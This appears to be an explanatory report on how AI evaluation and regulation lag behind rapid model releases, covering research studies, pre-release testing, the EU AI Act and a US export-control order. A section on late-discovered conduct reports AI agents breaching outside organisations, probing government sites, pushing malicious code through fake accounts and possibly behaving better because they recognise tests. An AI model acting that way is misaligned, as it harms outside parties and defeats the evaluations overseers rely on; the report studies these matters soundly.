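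Suppose half of all studies test model family X, which its developer has abandoned, and half test family Y, which gets regular updates. Both start with a lag of one quarter. Eight quarters later, the lag is nine quarters for X and still one for Y. If researchers keep the same mix, the average lag rises from one quarter to five. If they shift toward Y until only 25% of studies test X, the average rises to three, so the shift offsets half of the increase.

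Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared the average lag in real studies with what it would have been if the mix of model families had stayed as it was in 2023. With the 2023 mix, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters every quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by spring 2026. Researchers' move to newer families offset about 56% of this growth (95% interval 50 to 65%), so the lag actually grew by 0.329 quarters every quarter.

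The exact figures depend on some doubtful matching of names to models. The software that searched the abstracts treats plain "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 and dates that model's last release to early 2023. If a 2026 abstract mentions only ChatGPT, the study counts as about three years behind, even if it tested GPT-5. The release table also has no Claude model after Opus 4.5, so a June 2026 study that tested Opus 4.8 counts as two quarters behind even though it was up to date.

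Another rule makes studies look more current than they were. A paper that says only "GPT-4" counts as having tested the newest version of GPT-4 available when the paper was published. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed the oldest version of each family instead, the lag grew about twice as fast. The lag also grew, though more slowly, among papers that named a family still receiving updates, so the confusion over ChatGPT can't explain the whole trend.

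### Are trials late because they are slow?

Only 84 of the 11,628 records were randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance who uses a model. This makes it much easier to tell whether the model caused a difference. The median trial tested a model 21 months after its release, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post before other experts have reviewed them.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that careful work is late mainly because of which models researchers choose, rather than how long the work takes. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among papers on families still receiving updates, the models tested in trials were only 0.02 quarters older than those in other studies. If they are right, much of the delay is avoidable, because a trial can start with a newer model.

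But that last comparison rests on only 22 trials, and the rule for dating models hides the delay it is supposed to detect. Eleven of the trials name GPT-4. If one of them tested the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and appeared in spring 2025, its recorded lag could be zero instead of two years, because OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1.

A slow trial is also more likely to end up in the discontinued group. If researchers began testing GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was current, and published two years later, the method classifies their trial as testing a discontinued family. Looking only at active families therefore removes many of the trials that slowness would have hurt most. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that 22 trials can't rule out an effect of duration. Their result shows that researchers should check for a newer model before they start, but it doesn't show that a long trial can stay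 current.

Trials were also the least precise about what they had tested. Of the trials that named a model, half gave a version, an access date or a similar detail in the title or abstract, compared with 83% of studies that compared several models. A hospital that wants to apply an old result to a newer model has to know which version the researchers tested to tell how similar the two are.

The evidence is thinnest for agents. They were the fastest-growing subject in the collection, with 678 records, but only seven of those were trials or observational studies. Most of the rest may be good work on what agents can do, but it can't show what happens to patients when hospitals use them.

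### How far behind the best model

A model's age is only a rough guide to how outdated it is. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, but Opus was much more capable. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) therefore measured how far models trailed in capability. They identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science or other fields. For each paper, they compared the Epoch AI index score of the highest-scoring model tested with the best score available at the time of the test.

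The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about four points with each year of publication. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

To calculate how far evaluation runs behind the models, Gringras and Salahshoor needed to know when the tests took place. Only 18% of the 4,757 papers whose full text they could use for this gave a date. For the rest, they assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. The result changes a great deal with that assumption.

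| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap, in index points |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| Papers that state their test date (746) | 3.52 |

The 746 papers with a known test date and a model on the index tested models much closer to the best available than the headline figure suggests. One possible reason is that researchers usually test models well over 180 days before they publish, in which case most of them chose models that were nearly the best at the time. Another is that researchers careful enough to record the test date may also choose models more carefully. Only 28% of medical papers and 5% of coding papers gave one. The data can't separate these explanations.

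The uncertainty matters less to someone reading a new paper, because the figure of 14.84 compares the tested models with the best one available at about the time of publication. If the tests took place a year earlier, most of that gap built up while the researchers analysed their results and waited for a journal to publish them. The researchers started with a model that was already far behind if they ran the tests just before publication. Gringras and Salahshoor warn against subtracting one row from another to measure the effect of peer review, because the rows rest on assumed dates. Their study, like the medical one, does not show how much of the delay comes from slow work and how much from the choice of model.

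Gringras and Salahshoor had the same problem with the name "ChatGPT". Among papers from 2025 and early 2026, 995 had GPT-3.5 or an older model as their best, but only 207 of those named such a model explicitly. Most of the others just said "ChatGPT". Guessing the version from each paper's date instead lowered the median gap from 10.45 to 9.01, so unclear names distort the result much less than unknown dates do.

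### Old evidence is not wrong evidence

A paper can be 15 points behind and still be correct. If GPT-4o mini misreads heart traces, that finding will still be true of it in ten years. It may not be true of a different model, but abstracts often encourage readers to apply such findings more widely. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general. Even readers who know which model the researchers tested may not know how they used it. Among papers on models that can spend extra time reasoning before they answer, 21% of the full texts disclosed whether the researchers had switched this feature on.

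Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They found no clear evidence for the popular suspicion that papers with negative conclusions about AI used especially outdated models. The difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

Evidence that a model can do something probably stays valid longer than evidence that it can't. If a 2024 model passed a law exam, its successors very likely can too, but if it failed, they may now pass. Faults are harder to predict, as when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

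The obvious way to compare an old model with its replacement is to run the old test again on both, but this requires access to the old model. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested whether eight models gave the same analysis when asked to break down the same text several times. He used all eight through one commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks, so nobody can repeat the study as he designed it. The models were open, so someone with enough hardware might still be able to run copies, but the test wouldn't be quite the same.

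Sarkar also tested how reliable his ranking was by drawing new samples from his test texts thousands of times and re-ranking the models each time. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the samples, and the second worst kept its place in 86%. The top two kept their places in only 68%, and those in the middle in 27 to 48%. At least in this case, a small, quick study identified the worst models much more reliably than the best. A buyer with little time may therefore be able to use such a study to avoid a bad model, even if it can't identify the best one.

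### What a trial of mid-2025 models can still tell readers

One fear about AI is that it will help people without training make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmless stand-ins for the laboratory work involved. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

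Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the uncertainty range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish.

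The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the trial ended. Anthropic released two Opus models in that time and four more by late September. The trial lasted 57 days, almost the average interval between recent Opus releases, so even if the researchers had published on the last day, a model released on the first day would have been close to replacement.

Some of the results don't depend on which models the researchers used. The results from the 76 people without AI show how well beginners do with ordinary websites and videos, and will stay useful until the internet or the people change. A later trial could compare its results with theirs, though less reliably than with a new control group chosen at random.

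The trial also shows that a model can do very well on biology benchmarks without making much difference in a laboratory. Leading models had outperformed experts on tests of protocols and troubleshooting, but beginners using such models struggled to get correct answers when they needed particular DNA sequences and materials. A new model's high score is therefore not enough to show that it helps beginners do the work. The trial doesn't rule out that it helps, though, because later models may have improved at the steps where earlier ones failed.

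The trial's upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models of mid-2025, so anyone who cites the trial in late 2026 as proof that AI doesn't help beginners is making the mistake that Gringras and Salahshoor describe. The trial still gives readers a reason not to judge the danger by benchmarks alone, and a method for the next trial.

Between week 2 and week 8, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. An opinion survey in week 2 would have given a more favorable view of the models than one in week 8.

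### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers who get a model before its release avoid most of this delay, but they have to work quickly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often shared one connection with a usage cap, and they hit the cap before they could run large tests.

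These testers are unnamed, and their experience may not be typical. METR still had its ten business days with Opus 5.5 that September, though measuring a time horizon could have taken all ten. Caps on use also limit what testers can find. By the rule of three, a tester limited to 1,000 trials can't rule out a fault that occurs less often than about 3 times in 1,000.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Testers have a reason not to complain about limited access, since they depend on the company to let them test its next model.

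Evaluators can easily lose early access to new models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its launch on 1 September 2026, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relayed a Financial Times report. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had access.

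A letter from AISI published that month supports the report. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not give AISI a reason, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carried Bloomberg's account. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time, so the exclusion was not yet general.

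On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the latest models after all, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

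Narayan named only one of the models that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the announcement doesn't show when AISI got Opus 5.5. If AISI got it on 12 October, that was 20 days after its release, a third of the usual time between Opus models, and none of that delay came from testing. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

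### How a tight budget delays an alarm

Testers with full access can still notice a danger late if they can't afford hard enough tests. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates this for 2025 to 2030, with testers trying to notice when models reach a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds (about 291 hours).

A model's chance of completing a task falls along an S-shaped curve as the task gets longer. Bova assumed that time horizons double about every seven months, which moves the whole curve towards longer tasks at that pace. He also estimated from past data that a test costs about twice as much to run when the task would take a person twice as long. A thorough evaluation has to cover the range from tasks the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. These tasks get longer as models improve, so the cost of a thorough evaluation also doubles about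 every seven months. A testing team with a fixed budget that covers one thorough evaluation today would be able to afford half of one in seven months and a quarter of one in fourteen.

Bova assumed that testers who run short of money drop the hardest tasks first, since those cost the most. Suppose a test has five tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and running a task costs one unit per hour of that time. The full test costs 31 units, and dropping the longest task cuts that to 15, less than half.

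The effect of dropping a task depends on how the testers score the results. One common method is to give more points for harder tasks and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If five tasks are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, a perfect model scores 15. If the testers drop the hardest task, it scores only 10, and an alarm set at 11 will never go off, however dangerous the model is. In Bova's simulations, alarms based on this kind of score went off late when money was short, and often didn't go off at all before 2030. The delay figures cover only runs where the alarm eventually went off, so they leave out the worst cases.

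The other way, which METR uses, is to fit a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer and use it to estimate the task length at which the rate falls to 50%. In the simulations, this method triggered the alarm on time even with much smaller budgets, because results on the easier tasks were enough to fit the curve.

This is a good reason to prefer the curve, but the simulation's assumptions favored it. The simulated models followed exactly the type of curve that the method fits, and Bova gave every model the same slope for simplicity, although he had found that real slopes vary a lot. A real model might do well on every task up to eight hours and then fail at something that only longer tasks require. A curve fitted to the shorter tasks would not predict that failure.

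### When the models outgrow the tests

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list of time horizons, at 16 hours or more. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The threshold in Bova's simulation is about 18 times as high. To test whether a model had reached it, evaluators would need much longer tasks, and someone would first have to write them and measure how long people take to complete them.

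AISI came close to running out of hard tests that same month. It tests how well models carry out attacks on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. That left AISI without a range that every tested model had failed, but it can still use the harder one to tell whether later models are better, since 3 in 10 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

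This newer version came out under the same name a month after Mythos Preview launched, and it did better than the original. A test result can therefore go out of date before the developer announces a successor. The lag ratio leaves out such changes because it counts only releases under a new name.

AISI's forecasts went out of date as well. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber ability of AI models was doubling every eight months. By May it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and the newest models were ahead of even that trend. The November estimate implies that cyber ability grows almost threefold in a year, while the later one implies nearly sixfold growth.

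Even a very hard test may last little more than a year. Epoch AI introduced the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months is long enough to compare several generations of models. But evaluators can learn little about how models differ while nearly all of them fail a test or once nearly all of them pass, so the test is useful for only part of that time.

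Replacing a test that has become too easy can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with governments that want to use them.

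### Conduct that came to light late

All these tests check for things the testers thought of in advance. In 2026, AI companies also learned that their models had done things nobody had planned to test for, and sometimes they learned this from the victim.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a safety test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. METR published an independent account on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, which is extremely fast by the standards of published research. It probably helped that the attack hit a company able to notice it.

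Anthropic's case took longer to come out. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that on 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. The tests were misconfigured, so the breaches are evidence about Anthropic's precautions as well as its models. The company named Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. By then Opus 4.7 had two successors, the second released six days earlier, and Anthropic had also released Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 since April. Customers who chose between these models in May, June or most of July couldn't take the breaches into account. They also can't tell whether a model they use now descends from the internal one.

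*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. A customer deciding whether to trust one of these models needs to know which model was involved in the probing, and the word "agents" doesn't identify it.

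Developers can still check newer models for the same behaviour, but these disclosures came too late to affect the first decisions about models released in the meantime.

Several of these incidents happened inside companies, some before the model was on sale. Testing a model just before its release is too late to prevent that kind of harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Evaluators who share his view want outside testers to start during training, which would be easier if those testers worked inside the company.

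Later models may also behave better for reasons that are hard to establish. By 9 September, no more than eight days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, AISI had published a post about what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. In October, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Mythos 5's conduct during an AISI test had affected a real software developer. Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer ones had behaved better. But they disagreed about whether the newer models had improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

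Newer models may do better on a test because training has made the fault rarer, in which case discovering it late did little lasting damage. They may also do better because they recognise the test. In that case, they may behave just as badly in ordinary use, and evaluators have lost their best way of noticing. Repeating the test on each new release can't show which explanation is right, because results would improve either way.

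## What slow regulation can and cannot select

Governments are usually the slowest to select among AI models, but they can set conditions for models that don't exist yet. How much their slowness matters depends largely on what a law applies to.

### Four ideas about late control

The American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term *cultural lag* in his 1922 book *Social Change*. One part of a culture, often its technology, changes first, and the customs, institutions and laws connected with it take time to adjust. One of his examples was industrial machinery, which injured American workers for decades before states passed laws to compensate them.

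The *pacing problem*, a name associated with the legal scholar Gary Marchant, is narrower than Ogburn's lag. It is the gap between the speed of a new technology and the speed of the law meant to govern it. Ogburn's lag can end once society has adjusted to an invention, but a pacing problem can get worse even while legislators are working hard, because the technology keeps changing. A lag ratio above 1 for a regulator is a small-scale example of a pacing problem.

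The British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Passing laws faster wouldn't resolve this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators acting early still wouldn't know what the laws should say.

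Rapid replacement changes the dilemma somewhat, because a model that lasts a year has little time to become entrenched, and the developer can easily switch it off unless its weights are public. The product line, the software that companies build around it and the habits of its users do become entrenched. A late verdict on one model can still affect a later one.

Policymakers face an *evidence dilemma* over when to act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems are improving rapidly while "evidence on their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned only that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary.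 The 2026 edition adds that bad rules can be hard to remove, so Collingridge's point that established technologies are hard to change also applies to laws.

### One law, step by step

The European Union's AI Act shows how long each stage can take. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), came into force in August 2024, and its duties were set to start in stages until August 2027. The EU has since moved some of those dates.

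| Step | Date | A leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | GPT-3 |
| Parliament and Council sign it | 13 June 2024 | GPT-4o |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties | 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 |
| Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 |
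| Duties for high-risk uses begin | 2 December 2027 | About eight Opus releases after Opus 5 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products begin | 2 August 2028 | About twelve Opus releases after Opus 5 |

The last two rows assume that Anthropic keeps to its recent average of one Opus release every 60 days.

General-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. For the first year, the European Commission could not fine developers that ignored these duties.

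Models already on sale in August 2025 got two more years to comply. Anthropic had released Opus 4 that May, so it had until August 2027 to make the model comply. But by December 2026 it no longer offered Opus 4 through its API, so the deadline will never matter for that model.

Enforcement also takes time once the powers exist. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has sole charge of some of the products built on them. If a national authority asks it to act against one of those products, the Office has up to four months to say whether it intends to, and two new Opus models could appear before the investigation begins.

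The high-risk duties are the most demanding part of the Act for companies that use AI. They cover uses such as screening job applicants and scoring people for credit, and AI that acts as a safety component in products like lifts and medical devices. Companies will have to manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. These duties start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

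### Why the high-risk duties moved

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk uses, originally due on 2 August 2026, by 16 months. It postponed those for regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027, by 12 months. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to governments that were late in setting up the authorities needed to supervise companies.

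The standards are meant to turn general requirements into something an engineer can check. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, and a standard can describe how to test that. If a company follows an approved standard, the authorities presume that it has met the matching requirement. The European standards bodies were due to finish by August 2025 but had slipped to 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter. Without the standards, companies would have to prove compliance another way, which is harder and costs more.

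The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) also mentions delays in appointing the bodies that check whether products comply. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that the Commission was late with its guidance too, and quotes the industry group Chamber of Progress, which argued that companies should get the same extra time that policymakers had given themselves. IAPP adds that some EU lawmakers wondered how far large technology companies had influenced the proposal, which followed months of US government pressure to loosen the rules.

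The EU could have applied the law without the missing standards. In answers published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission points out that the standards are voluntary and companies can comply without them. The EU chose the postponement to spare companies and authorities extra cost, although it leaves people without the new protections for longer. The official reasons do not include the speed at which developers replace models, and the EU would have missed its own deadlines even if every developer had stopped releasing models in 2024.

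The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies therefore know when the duties begin, but the standards could be late again. If they are, the Commission says it will publish guidelines to use in their place.

The amendment took about eight months to get from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees agreed theirs five days later (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*, 2026). Even so, Anthropic released five Opus models in those eight months.

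### Three days to suspend Fable 5

Some governments act much faster than the EU did. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

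The letter used export controls, which let the government require a licence before a company gives foreigners access to sensitive technology. Anthropic couldn't easily tell foreign users from American ones at that scale, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models available. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable 5's successor arrived 84 days after Fable 5, so the government's lag ratio was 3 ÷ 84, or about 0.04.

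Anthropic said the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. It believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government said a trusted partner had found it, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, known software flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

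Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave Congress a different account in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the decision, because this kind of letter doesn't require it. An ordinary export licence application can involve the State, Defense and Energy departments.

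Skipping that review helps explain how quickly the government acted, but it also meant that fewer people checked the judgement. The government hasn't published its evidence, and Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. If Anthropic was right, the order removed one model for a weakness that its rivals shared, so customers who switched were no safer. If the government was right, the order dealt with a serious danger within days. Neither side said what technical changes led to the reversal, so it's unclear whether Fable 5 was any safer when it came back.

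The government had therefore solved the pacing problem in this case, but not the Collingridge dilemma. It could easily stop a model that had been on sale for three days, but hardly anyone knew yet what harm the model might do.

The order also influenced other companies. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 later that month to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, though it warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default. An executive order from June lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company volunteer, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". That threat can outlast the two models named in the letter. It may also lead companies to avoid whatever they think displeased the government, though this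 is hard to do well because the letter didn't say what it was.

Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes export controls as a blunt tool. Shortly before the Commerce Department lifted its block on Mythos 5, it let a list of trusted organisations use the model. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules for all of them.

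CAISI's testing agreements are a less forceful kind of quick action. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, after Mythos alarmed national security officials in April. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Kessler's testimony suggests that the Commerce Department is now willing to act on the results.

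### What a rule applies to

A rule that takes a long time to make can still affect new models if it doesn't depend on the old model still being in use. Rules can apply to a named model, any model above some threshold, a developer's procedures or a particular use of AI.

| The rule applies to | Example | When a successor arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A named model | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The government has to decide again |
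| A threshold | EU duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing | Covers the successor if it is above the threshold |
| A developer's procedures | New York's RAISE Act | Covers the successor if the developer is still covered |
| A use | EU ban on AI for making intimate images without consent | Covers any model that people use this way |

An order against a named model is useful in an emergency, but if it took two years, it would matter mainly for open-weight models.

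Thresholds last longer, but they go out of date too. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the computing needed to achieve it falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers need only 10²⁵ operations, so a model can have the ability without the extra duties. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, and from letting models use more computing while they answer. A threshold for training computing doesn't count the computing a model uses to answer.

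A threshold based on what a model can do avoids that problem, but someone has to measure each new model, so regulators can apply the rule only as fast as evaluators can test. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so the evaluators' results may also be wrong.

Laws that put duties on developers don't have to be rewritten for each model, because the duties continue when a covered company replaces one model with another. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety procedures and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also puts duties on developers.

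In the Price equation, recalling a bad model works through the covariance term, because it takes users away from that model. A duty on developers can work through the transmission term by changing how they make the successor, so it can have an effect even if no regulator ever judges a particular model. But a company can follow every procedure and still produce a model with a serious fault that the procedures weren't designed to catch.

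Rules about uses also last well. In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. According to the preamble, the authorities will judge those steps partly by whether they match the state of the art. A safeguard that was good enough for one model may therefore be too weak for its successor, even if the law hasn't changed.

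This ban was not among the changes the Commission listed in November 2025, yet it was law by the following July. The harm was already widespread and easy to recognise, so legislators didn't need a long study to define it. A similar rule against a slow harm, such as extra hospital returns caused by poor discharge letters, would be much harder to write and enforce.

The high-risk duties are also tied to uses, but they exempt systems already on sale when the duties begin. A system loses this exemption if its design changes significantly, so replacing its AI model can mean the provider has to comply in full. Suppose two companies sell software for screening job applicants in November 2027. One redesigns its product around a new model the following February and has to meet all the new requirements. The other keeps its old design and remains exempt, perhaps for years.

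The law therefore applies sooner to products that companies redesign often. But the exemption also gives companies a reason to keep an old system even when a new one would be better, although a company that falls far behind its competitors will probably have to update eventually.

### Where Australia lost time

Australia's response to a rogue AI agent helps show which step in a regulator's response takes longest. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the government about the incident in September, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. On 10 November, the government announced that it would create a regulator and make safety standards for advanced AI compulsory.

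That was 145 days after the breach. The government did not learn of it for roughly the first three months, then spent about two more investigating and deciding what to do. OpenAI had launched its GPT-6 models by then.

Australia was already planning an AI law before the breach. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* reported in July on a speech in which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he wanted national AI standards in law and expected a bill in early 2027. The speech was largely about data centres and paying artists whose work companies use for training. The breach seems to have added safety duties to a process already under way, which is quicker than starting a new one.

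Under the proposal described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to keep their models secure during development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government rapidly of incidents, and adapt as the standards change. Because these duties fall on developers, they would apply to models that don't exist yet. But the announcement included no draft law or start date, and it did not specify which companies or models would be covered.

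A parliamentary committee has since suggested how the system might work. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2 December 2026) reports that the committee made 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself. The committee wants evaluators to work inside the companies with "employee-like access". It also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of certain mandatory incident reports, although they could still investigate independently. Without this protection, a company that discovers a breach has a reason not to look further.

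Compulsory reporting directly addresses the three-month delay in Australia. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, the government might have heard about the breach in June, provided OpenAI knew about it by then. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a reporting deadline works best alongside a duty to monitor what models do.

Other governments are further behind. Britain had not published a consultation on an AI bill by mid-September, according to a round-up on the legal news site Mondaq, although a parliamentary committee had just called the existing law "patchy and confused".

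### The case for waiting

Slow legislation can also produce better law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, because hardly anyone outside the field used them then. Parliament and the Council were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added a chapter on such models before adopting the Act. If the EU had passed it within a year, it would have needed a second law almost immediately.

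Early rules can also preserve a belief that later turns out to be wrong. When the EU chose its computing threshold, the amount of computing used to train a model was a fairly good guide to its capability, but it has become a worse one since. The Commission can update the number without a new act of Parliament, but the idea of measuring risk by training computing will be harder to remove.

How long legislators should wait depends heavily on how easily they can undo a mistake. Suppose they think a rule has a 60% chance of being right. If it is right, it prevents 10 units of harm a year, and if it is wrong, it causes 5 units a year until they repeal it. They can act now, or wait a year and find out for certain whether it is right. Acting now prevents an expected 0.6 × 10 = 6 units of harm during that year, but causes an expected 0.4 × 5 = 2 units for each year that a wrong rule stays in force.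 Acting now is therefore better only if they can repeal a wrong rule in under three years.

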